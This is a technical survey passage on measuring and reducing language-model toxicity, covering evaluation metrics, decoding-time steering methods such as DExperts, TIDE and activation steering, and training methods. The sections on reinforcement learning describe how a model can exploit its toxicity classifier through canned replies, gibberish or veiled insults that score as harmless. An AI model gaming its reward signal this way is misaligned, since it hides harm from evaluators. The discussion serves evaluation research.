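Scoring each prompt by the worst of its 25 continuations magnifies this error. If one continuation in 1,000 ended in such a fragment, and the classifier flagged it each time, up to 2.5% of prompts would count as toxic for that reason alone. That hardly matters when the base model's toxicity probability is 48%, but it would account for most of a result of 1%.

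Welbl and colleagues also found that 20 tokens can be too little context for judging whether a text is toxic. They address both problems by sampling longer texts and then deleting the unfinished sentence at the end. The texts need to be longer because many 20-token continuations don't contain a complete sentence, so deleting the unfinished one would leave nothing to score. When they repeated their automatic tests this way, the overall pattern of results was similar. Automatic scores also tended to agree better with human ratings on the longer texts.

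The similar pattern suggests that cut-off words hadn't distorted their main comparisons much. But the remedy makes new results harder to compare with old ones, because a longer text is more likely to contain an insult. A similar problem affects the results of Surana and colleagues, who report that a steered GPT-2 produced non-toxic text 100% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts but 98.5% of the time on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of subtler hate speech. They allowed 20 tokens in the first test and 30 in the second. The prompts probably account for some of the difference, but the extra ten tokens may too.

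### Is the text still any good?

Toxicity scores can't distinguish a good continuation from an empty or irrelevant one, so most experiments include at least one measure of quality. The most common is perplexity. A second model, usually a larger one, reads the continuation and assigns a probability *q* to each token given everything before it. Perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

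If the second model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, equivalent to a random choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A good model gives low probability to many of the tokens in garbled text, so the text's perplexity is high.

Low perplexity only means that text is predictable, and repetitive text is very predictable. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a continuation that its steering method produced after an abusive prompt. The continuation ends with "I'm a writer" three times in a row. Its toxicity score is 0.0007, and by the third repetition a second model would probably assign each word a high probability. The untreated model also repeated itself, with "I'm not sure what to do" appearing three times in one continuation, so steering didn't necessarily cause the repetition.

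Perplexity can also go up when nothing is wrong with the text. After a hostile prompt, an insult may be the most likely continuation. A steering method that replaces the insult with a sensible, civil sentence can raise perplexity because that sentence is less likely.

The choice of second model changes the result as well. Saglam and Kalogerias normally use a larger model from the same family, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to assess the 8-billion-parameter one. When they used a Qwen model to assess every family, perplexity rose by 23% to 58% for the models that weren't from the Qwen family. The order of two models flipped:

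| Second model | Perplexity of text by Llama 3.1-8B | Perplexity of text by Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model from the writer's own family | 3.54 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-14B for both | 4.46 | 4.09 |

Saglam and Kalogerias take the same-family perplexity figures as confirmation that Llama is the more fluent of the two models. This is weak confirmation because each figure comes from a different second model. Same-family perplexity works well for comparing a model with a steered version of itself, which is what most detoxification papers need, but it can't show which of two unrelated models writes better.

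Some papers use "perplexity" for a different test, in which the steered model predicts a fixed set of clean text. Singh and colleagues do this with Wikipedia articles. Their method raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 7.71 to 9.19 while lowering its average toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.31. This test can show that steering has damaged the model's general language ability. But it doesn't use the continuations from the toxicity test, so a model could do well on it and still answer hostile prompts by repeating "I'm a writer".

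To detect repetition, researchers divide the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) by the total number of n-grams. "I'm a writer. I'm a writer. I'm a writer." has nine words, three of them different, so its distinct-1 score is 3/9, or 0.33. It has eight pairs of neighbouring words, three of them different, so its distinct-2 score is 3/8, or 0.375. Pooling all 25 continuations of a prompt before counting also shows whether a model gives nearly the same continuation every time.

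Nonsense such as "Purple seldom carpets under Thursday" gets an excellent score on this measure because it never repeats a word. Short texts also score well because they have few chances to repeat a word, so a model that has started ending its texts early can look more diverse than before.

Perplexity and distinct n-grams do not reliably catch a fluent, varied continuation that is unrelated to the prompt, so researchers mostly use human annotators to check relevance. Welbl and colleagues showed annotators both the prompt and the continuation, and asked whether the text was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent in topic and style. Annotators answered each question "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

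Human ratings cost much more than automatic ones, so the samples are small. Welbl and colleagues used 300 texts for each setting they tested, and a sample that size could easily miss a fault that affects one text in 500. Rating consistency of style is also awkward for a detoxified model, because the continuation that best matches the style of an abusive prompt is more abuse. A model that changes the tone, as its developers wanted, may therefore score lower.

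### What experiments in 2026 keep and change

Recent papers still use parts of the 2020 protocol, but few keep all of it. Shao and colleagues keep the 25 continuations, the 20-token limit and both of the original metrics, but take their prompts from ToxiGen. They replace Perspective with Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the company Unitary that researchers can run on their own computers. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) also uses Detoxify, with one continuation for each of 30,000 of the original prompts. The table compares several set-ups.

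| | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Classifier | Main toxicity figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts | 25 | Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability |
| Shao and colleagues | ToxiGen | 25 | Detoxify | Expected maximum toxicity, toxicity probability |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | Hard subset of RealToxicityPrompts, and two other sets | 3 in the main tests | Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity, mean score, toxicity probability |
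| Surana and colleagues | Part of RealToxicityPrompts | 1 | Perspective | Share of continuations below 0.5 |
| Zhou | 30,000 from RealToxicityPrompts | 1 | Detoxify | Mean score, mean of the worst tenth, shape of the tail |

The hard subset contains 1,199 prompts labelled "challenging". It probably comes from a finding in the 2020 paper that, for 1,225 prompts, each of the five untreated models produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. The prompts are ordinary web sentences that earlier models continued with toxic text, though Singh and colleagues, who also use this subset, describe them as intentionally designed to elicit it.

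Saglam and Kalogerias chose the subset because modern models produce little toxic text on the other prompts. The subset also takes much less computation, since 1,199 prompts with 25 continuations each give about 30,000 texts to score instead of 2.5 million. Results on the subset can show whether one method removes more toxicity than another under unusually bad conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model produces toxic text in normal use. They also can't identify a model that is worse than GPT-2 Large, whose toxicity probability of 0.991 is already close to the maximum of 1.

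Singh and colleagues report the average Detoxify score as a percentage, such as 50.39% for untreated Mistral-7B. This percentage doesn't measure the share of continuations that are toxic. An average of about 0.5 could come from half the texts scoring near 1 and half near 0, or from every text scoring 0.5, and the toxic share could differ greatly between those cases.

### When scores pile up near 1

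Averages say little about a model's rarest and worst outputs. Two models could have the same average score while one of them occasionally produces something far more extreme. Zhou tested whether a standard tool from the statistics of floods and financial crashes could detect such a difference. It looks only at scores above a high cutoff *u* and fits a curve to how quickly they thin out:

$$P(S-u>y\mid S>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

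Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the probability of extreme values falls slowly. If ξ is zero, it falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, the values have a hard upper limit. Zhou fixed the hypotheses, sample size and success criteria before the main runs, which used four instruction-tuned models.

A Detoxify score can't exceed 1, and the raw scores had piled up near this limit. Among the top 1% of scores for one model, Mistral-Nemo, 14% were above 0.9. A violent threat in a piece of fiction, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument on a bus or train all scored between 0.995 and 0.998. With the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the raw scores, ξ came out between 0.9 and 1.2 for all four models, which wrongly implied very heavy tails. When Zhou raised the cutoff to the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo fell to −1.01, which indicates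 a hard upper limit.

Zhou addresses the problem by converting each score *s* to its logit, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which spreads out the scores near the limit. A score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. After the conversion, the curve fitted all four models at the 99th percentile and ξ was between −0.18 and 0, so the apparent heavy tails had come from the classifier's scale.

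Another spurious difference came from a small sample. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Only 5% of scores lie above the 95th percentile, so each pilot estimate relied on 100 texts. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 texts above the cutoff, or about 31,400 prompts. The hard subset, with one continuation per prompt, would provide about 60 texts above the cutoff.

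Zhou found no pair of models whose tails differed reliably once their averages and worst tenths matched. But only one pair matched closely enough to test, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the 0.10 that Zhou had required in advance. The evidence that the models' tails are alike is therefore much weaker than the evidence against trusting tail estimates from raw scores.

The pile-up also affects expected maximum toxicity, though less. Once a model's worst continuations all score above 0.99, the metric barely changes if they get worse. Toxicity probability is unaffected because it depends only on whether scores fall above or below 0.5. Converting scores to logits helps with fitting the curve but doesn't make them a measure of severity.

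## How can toxic text be avoided while it is being generated?

Decoding-time methods change how the program picks the next words without changing the model's weights. The simplest ones work on finished continuations, others adjust the next token's probabilities, and the deepest alter the values the model computes to produce those probabilities. Each method also needs information about what counts as toxic, such as a word list, labelled comments or a classifier.

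### Keeping the best of several drafts

The method that needs the least access to the model is to sample several continuations, score each one with a toxicity classifier and keep the one with the lowest score. It works with any language model, including one available only through an API.

Generating several drafts and using a classifier to choose a non-toxic one works best when toxic continuations are fairly rare. Suppose 40% of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, the drafts are independent and the classifier makes no mistakes. The chance that four drafts are all toxic is then 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. For a more hostile prompt, where 90% of continuations are toxic, the chance is 66%. Generating four drafts also takes four times as much computation as generating one.

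Classifier errors can make the program more likely to keep a toxic draft. If the classifier misses a fifth of toxic texts, then out of 100 drafts for the hostile prompt, the 10 harmless ones and 18 of the 90 toxic ones will get low scores. The low-scoring draft that the program keeps is therefore more likely to be toxic than harmless.

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) compared this kind of re-ranking with methods that rewrite the prompt or steer the model during generation. Every method reduced the mismatch between the text's toxicity and each user's own sensitivity to toxic language, by 28% to 47%. Because the aim was to match users' sensitivity rather than minimize toxicity, the comparison doesn't show which method would remove the most toxicity.

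### Changing the odds of individual words

A word blocklist sets the probability of every listed word to zero and rescales the rest. People compile the list, so this method needs no classifier. Gehman and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell only from 0.47 to 0.42, since text can be insulting without containing any listed word.

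Vocabulary shifting raises the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, making the model more likely to choose them. Gehman and colleagues used documents labelled toxic or non-toxic to learn how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary is associated with either kind of text. The method lowered toxicity probability to 0.39.

Both methods treat a word the same way wherever it appears, so "pig" gets the same adjustment in "the farmer fed the pig" as in "you greedy pig". Liu and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem, where a word that no sensible blocklist would include leads to toxic text. After the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the next word "her" could lead to a description of violence, while "his" might lead to "his coat".

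### Steering with a second language model

GeDi and DExperts take context into account by running smaller language models alongside the main one. GeDi, from 2020, uses one small model that can predict the next token as if the text were either toxic or non-toxic. This model was trained on labelled text, with a marker indicating the class. GeDi then uses Bayes' rule to turn the two predictions into a classification.

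For example, suppose the text so far is equally likely in both modes. The small model gives the next word "idiot" a probability of 0.02 in toxic mode and 0.001 in non-toxic mode. The probability that the text is non-toxic if it continues with "idiot" is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.02}\approx 0.05$$

If "colleague" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.006, the same calculation gives 0.75. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for each word by these values, raised to a power that sets the strength of the steering. With a power of 1, the probability of "colleague" relative to "idiot" rises by a factor of about 16. Running the small model once in each mode gives a value for every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to score tens of thousands of possible next tokens separately.

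DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two extra models. One is an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and the other an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step, all three models compute a logit for every token. If *z* is the main model's logit, *z*⁺ the expert's and *z*⁻ the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\big)$$

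The number α sets the strength. Here is the calculation for a vocabulary of just two tokens, with α = 2:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's logit | 2 | 1 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −1 | 0.5 |
| New logit | 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Probability before | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability after | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The anti-expert gives token A a higher probability than the expert does, so A goes from likely to unlikely. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's original probability by the expert-to-anti-expert probability ratio raised to the power α, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

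Liu and colleagues trained the two extra models on comments that Jigsaw had released with human toxicity ratings. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. Both models therefore learned the style of online comments, but the effect of that style largely cancels out when one model's logits are subtracted from the other's.

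Steering could also raise the probability of a token that makes no sense, so DExperts first limits the choice to the main model's nucleus, the set of its most likely tokens. The experts can rerank these tokens but can't add others. All three models need the same vocabulary because the method combines their logits token by token.

### Changing the hidden states

PPLM, short for plug-and-play language models, changes a language model's hidden states. Each layer of the model produces a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. The model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden states.

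PPLM attaches a small toxicity classifier to the language model's hidden states. Before the program picks each token, it calculates the gradient of the classifier's output, which shows how a small change to each number in the hidden states would raise or lower the toxicity score. It then moves the hidden states in the direction that lowers the score and recomputes the next-token probabilities. The classifier has to work on hidden states, whereas the one used in re-ranking scores finished text.

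Because of these extra calculations, PPLM took about 14 seconds per continuation in the 2020 experiments, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. At that rate, generating 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, one after another, would take PPLM more than a year and plain GPT-2 less than six days.

### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used 10,000 randomly chosen non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and otherwise followed the 2020 procedure. Because PPLM was slow, they tested it on only 1,000 prompts. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

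| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.6 |
| The non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.4 |

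DExperts with large experts had a lower toxicity probability than GeDi, and its perplexity was little more than half of GeDi's. Human raters also judged its text less toxic than each alternative's more often than they judged it more toxic.

Text sampled directly from the non-toxic expert was only slightly less toxic than text from untreated GPT-2, so most of the benefit came from contrasting the two experts. A version that used the main model in place of the non-toxic expert still did better than GeDi on toxicity, but its text was more repetitive, with distinct-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73.

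DExperts also needed little data. Experts trained on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text lowered expected maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, after roughly three minutes of training on one graphics processor. The method also reduced the toxicity probability of a version of GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111, even though the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

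PPLM had almost no effect in the 2021 test, which is harder to explain because a year earlier Gehman and colleagues had measured a toxicity probability of 0.17 for it, the lowest of any method they tried. The earlier test used a smaller GPT-2, fewer samples and a different sampling rule, and Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit the larger model. Because the tests differed in so many ways, neither result is a good guide to how well PPLM works in general.

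### Adjusting the prompt's numbers

Several methods from 2026 need neither extra language models nor gradients from inside the main model. TIDE, by Saglam and Kalogerias, changes only the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the model.

TIDE generates a continuation and gets its score from Perspective. It then adds small random changes to the embeddings, typically in eight different ways, and generates and scores a continuation for each. If a change lowers the score, the method moves the embeddings in that direction, and if it raises the score, in the opposite one. Write *X* for the embeddings, Φ(*X*) for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, *U*ᵢ for the *i*-th random change and μ for its size. With *N* changes, the estimated direction of increasing toxicity is

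$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

TIDE steps in the opposite direction and repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, for at most ten rounds. The changes are so small that converting the embeddings back into words gives exactly the original prompt.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B. They compared it with older methods, including RAD (2023), which uses a trained reward model to adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens. On the 1,199 hard prompts, with three continuations each at a temperature of 0.1, GPT-2 Large gave these results:

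| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 0.527 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 0.297 | 7.5 |
| RAD, at its closest setting in perplexity | 0.120 | 0.209 | 5.5 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.5 |

TIDE's toxicity probability is close to zero largely because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the experiment counts toxic continuations with the same classifier and threshold. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the texts with Detoxify, expected maximum toxicity on GPT-2 Large was nearly the same for TIDE (0.114) and RAD (0.121). On Qwen3-4B, TIDE's was clearly lower, at 0.091 compared with 0.237 for RAD.

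The comparison omits the simplest alternative, re-ranking, which draws several continuations and keeps the best. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE needed an average of 3.17 rounds of nine continuations each, so it generated and scored nearly 30 continuations per prompt. Re-ranking 30 continuations would take about as much computation. It might do badly at a temperature of 0.1, where the continuations would be nearly identical, but at a temperature of 1 it would be competitive with TIDE. TIDE took 4.4 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.6 for RAD.

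### Removing toxic directions

Most of the other new methods are forms of activation steering, which changes hidden states as PPLM does but works out most of the change in advance. In the basic version, researchers run toxic and non-toxic examples through a model, average the hidden states of each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction that they can add to the hidden states during generation. The method takes very little computation and needs no information about toxicity beyond the examples' labels.

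Singh and colleagues look for several directions and remove them. They first had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and scored the results with a classifier. They then deleted one token at a time and scored the text again, marking a token as toxic if deleting it lowered the score enough. For each marked token, they calculated which change to the last hidden state would most increase its probability. Finally, they used a standard decomposition to find the few directions, *V*, that these changes have most in common. During generation, the method replaces each last hidden state *h* with

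$$h'=h-\beta\,VV^{\top}h$$

The term *VV*ᵀ*h* is the part of the hidden state that lies along the toxic directions. With β = 0.5, the method halves that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

Singh and colleagues tested four models on the hard prompts, using average Detoxify scores. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.31 on Mistral-7B and from 0.51 to 0.36 on GPT-J-6B, but hardly changed on GPT-2 Medium (0.543 to 0.539). Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. But DETOX, an earlier method that also removes toxic directions, lowered GPT-2 Medium's score to 0.245, so the problem more likely lies in the directions Singh's team found, or in changing only the last layer.

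DETOX also came close on Mistral-7B, with a score of 0.35. Removing the directions only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better, reducing Mistral's score to 0.29. This raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 8.6, whereas removing them at every step raised it to 9.2.

### Choosing which parts to steer

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 in total. An older method, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a simple classifier on the output of each head and steers the heads whose outputs best predict toxicity. However, a head could predict toxicity well without causing it, for instance if it responds to a topic that often attracts abuse.

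In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to select the heads that cause toxic text. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the text would be toxic if a certain feature of the head's output were present and non-toxic if it were absent. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so they use a statistical model to estimate a lower bound on this probability. The estimate assumes that the model captures the influences the heads share, such as topic and style, so they describe the ranking as a principled way to choose heads, not as full proof of causation.

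After choosing the heads, the method steers them towards the average for non-toxic text, exactly as ITI does, so comparing the two is a good test of the selection. On prompts based on ToxiGen, the average Detoxify score of LLaMA-3-8B was 0.250 without steering, 0.208 with ITI and 0.183 with the new selection. Perplexity was 13.0, 19.4 and 13.0 respectively. The gain was less clear on ParaDetox, a set of toxic sentences with human rewrites. ITI scored 0.379 and the new method 0.364, a smaller difference than the stated margins of error. Two people also rated 60 continuations from each version. Their average toxicity ratings followed the same order, but the gap between the two methods was equivalent to about one text in 60.

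Steering more heads can reduce toxicity but make the text less coherent. With five heads steered, Mistral-7B had an average toxicity of 0.25 and a perplexity of 10. With 18 heads steered at the same strength, toxicity fell to 0.05, but perplexity rose to 72 and an LLM judge rated the text close to incoherent.

### Steering no more than necessary

Such failures have led researchers to look for the smallest correction that works. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, borrow a method from engineering that balances the distance from a target against the size of the correction. A change to an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify or weaken it. To predict this effect, the researchers approximate each layer with a linear function. During generation, they measure how far the hidden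 state is from the target, and the method makes no correction if the state is already there.

In five tests on 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the new method reduced the share of toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12%, or from about 257 in 5,000 to 6. Toxicity was measured with a classifier built on RoBERTa, an open model that researchers can run themselves. Perplexity rose from 6.7 to 8.4. ActAdd, which adds a fixed direction, reduced toxicity to 0.56%, but it also lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 66% to 48%, compared with 67% under the new method. On the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, the new method reduced toxicity from 3.72% to 0.22% with almost no increase in perplexity.

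Another way to steer less is to steer only some of the tokens. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measure how well each hidden state already matches the desired direction and keep a running average over recent tokens. The further the text has drifted from that direction, the more likely their method is to steer the next token. In tests of emotion control, steering about half the tokens had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

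In another experiment, Gemma 2 2B received ordinary instructions while being steered away from toxicity. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23 to 41, and the LLM judge GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one only 43% of the time. When the method chose half the tokens to steer, perplexity was 24 and the judge preferred the steered answer 56% of the time. When half the tokens were chosen at random, perplexity was 30 and the judge preferred the steered answer 50% of the time. The improvement over steering every token therefore came from which tokens the method chose as well as from steering fewer of them.

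These gains may depend on the model. Fereidouni and colleagues compared ways of limiting steering, using settings that produced equal toxicity. Their own method preserved more of Gemma-3's MMLU score than the alternatives, but all the methods did about equally well on the smaller Qwen-3 1.7B.

### A different test from 2021

The newer methods work on several families of models, and activation steering avoids PPLM's enormous cost. How much better they are at removing toxicity is difficult to tell, because the tests have changed along with the methods:

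| Method and model | Prompts | Classifier | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, GPT-2 Large (2021) | 10,000 non-toxic | Perspective | Toxicity probability, 25 draws | 0.520 | 0.128 |
| TIDE, GPT-2 Large | 1,199 hard | Perspective | Toxicity probability, 3 draws | 0.639 | 0.003 |
| Singh and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Hard subset | Detoxify | Average score | 0.50 | 0.31 |
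| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | Based on ToxiGen | Detoxify | Average score | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Skifstad and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1,000 random | RoBERTa | Toxic fraction | 5.14% | 0.12% |

Other recent work also uses RoBERTa classifiers. Fereidouni and colleagues use one with 10 continuations per prompt. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses one on 1,000 prompts and adds Llama3-8B-Instruct as an LLM judge.

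The choice of prompts alone can greatly change how much toxicity is measured. Skifstad and colleagues found that only 3% to 5% of continuations from the untreated models in their main comparison were toxic on random prompts from the 2020 set. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, which retrains models instead of steering them, used ToxiGen prompts as a stress test. Perspective flagged 34% to 40% of the responses to those prompts from four models already tuned to follow instructions.

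Even the ranking of the older methods depends on the test. In 2021, DExperts had a lower toxicity probability than GeDi (0.128 against 0.217). When Saglam and Kalogerias ran both again on the same GPT-2 Large, with harder prompts and a lower temperature, GeDi had the lower probability (0.250 against 0.562). The low temperature may explain much of this reversal, as it did for SASA, because the nucleus may then contain only one token, in which case the two experts can't affect which token is chosen.

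## What happens when one classifier both trains a model and grades it?

Unlike decoding-time methods, training-based methods change a model's weights, usually so that it writes less toxic text without extra processing during generation. People can't read millions of training documents, so researchers mostly use a toxicity classifier to choose which ones the model learns from. They often use the same classifier to grade the finished model.

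### Dropping toxic documents

The most direct approach is to filter the training data. Welbl and colleagues used the Perspective API to score documents in C4, a large collection of web text, for toxicity. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest.

| Documents dropped | Share of C4 left | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
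|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Only about 0.6% of C4 documents reach the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, so even the mildest filter removed about 25 times as many documents as that threshold would have. The strictest filter removed another 35% of the corpus and lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.20 to 0.17. It also made the model worse at predicting text, particularly text by and about marginalised groups.

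Training from scratch is expensive, so domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues training an existing model on selected text. Gehman and colleagues used the 2% of their web corpus with the lowest Perspective scores, about 150,000 documents. In 2022, Wang, Ping and colleagues instead had each model write its own training text (*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*). They generated 100,000 documents and trained the model further on the half with the lowest Perspective scores. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, DAPT lowered toxicity probability over all prompts from 59% to 43%, while the self-generated text lowered it to 37% with a third as many documents.

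Training on self-generated text reduced toxicity less in larger models. All five model sizes that Wang and colleagues tested started with toxicity between 57% and 59%, which suggests that the toxicity came from their shared training data. The training lowered toxicity by 27 percentage points for the smallest model (126 million parameters) but only 16 for the largest (530 billion).

Wang and colleagues also tried training on comments from one of Jigsaw's public datasets that people had labelled non-toxic. This raised toxicity probability slightly, to 61%. They suspect the cause was the comments' average toxicity score, which was much higher than that of the self-generated text. People can label a comment "not toxic" even if it is brusque, whereas a document from the lowest-scoring 2% is mild by the classifier's own standard. Since Perspective also graded the models, we can't tell from this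 experiment how much of the benefit came from milder text and how much from choosing the text with the same classifier that graded the models.

### Labelling text instead of dropping it

Control tokens let a model learn from toxic text without imitating it by default. Before training, a program puts a "good" marker in front of passages that pass a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the others. The model learns how text continues after each marker, and researchers then put the "good" marker before every prompt.

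*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) uses two such markers from the start of training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that each sentence or line gets its own marker, and that during generation the program sets the probability of both markers to zero so the model can't switch to "bad" halfway through. A stricter threshold leaves fewer passages marked "good" but, unlike in filtering, doesn't reduce the amount of text the model learns from.

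*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses five markers and repeats the labelling as the model changes. GPT-2 Large first continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective scores the continuations for toxicity. A program sorts them into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and gives each group its own marker. The model trains on all five groups, then writes new continuations after the marker for the least toxic group. The program adds these to the pool and sorts it again, and the cycle repeats. Because each group is always a fifth of the current pool, a text needs an ever lower score to reach the least toxic group.

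On the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the 2021 DExperts comparison, Quark lowered toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035. The figure for DAPT was 0.360.

### Using the score as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains the model directly on the classifier's score. The model writes a continuation *y* and receives a reward, usually 1 − *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the continuation's Perspective score. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward continuations more likely.

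A single reward for a whole text doesn't show which part earned it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, therefore query Perspective after every sentence and reward each one for the change it makes:

$$r_j=P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Suppose a text starts with a score of 0, and its score is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.55 after three. The rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence gets nearly all of the penalty. The rewards add up to −0.55, the negative of the final score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The total therefore ranks texts the same way as 1 − *P*(*y*), but rewarding each sentence gives the model more precise feedback.

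Wu and colleagues drew four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged those scores. The average was 0.192 for untreated GPT-2 Large, 0.130 with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) kept the whole-text reward but used GPT-3.5 to mark the passages responsible for it, then adjusted the rewards for those tokens. This gave a toxicity probability of 0.007, compared with 0.044 for PPO with the Perspective reward alone.

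A classifier can also determine which replies a model is trained to prefer. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, sampled five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from a base version of Gemma-3-1B. For each comment, they trained the model to prefer the reply that a RoBERTa toxicity classifier scored as least toxic over the one it scored as most toxic. On 100 new comments, the share of replies that the same classifier labeled toxic fell from 23% to 11%.

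### What the drift penalty prevents

A model that answers every prompt with "The museum opens at ten on weekdays" would earn almost the full toxicity reward. To prevent this, researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R(x,y)=r(y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the toxicity reward, π is the probability the model being trained gives to the continuation *y* after prompt *x*, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

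Suppose the original model would write the museum sentence after a given prompt one time in a million, and the new model always writes it. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1, so the canned answer's net score is negative. Raising the probability of a sensible reply from 1% to 5% adds a penalty of only 0.16.

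The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to text the reward classifier has learned to score. Without the penalty, a model might learn to produce gibberish that happens to score near zero.

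The penalty still lets the new model differ a lot from the original. Faal and colleagues start with β = 0.1 and adjust it during training to keep the divergence near 18. If 18 is the total over a 20-token continuation, the divergence is 0.9 per token, so the new model typically gives each token it writes about 2.5 times the probability the original model gave it.

The penalty also does not discourage harmful text that the original model already writes easily and the classifier scores as harmless. A veiled insult that meets both conditions gets a high reward and almost no penalty.

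### Rewriting the training text

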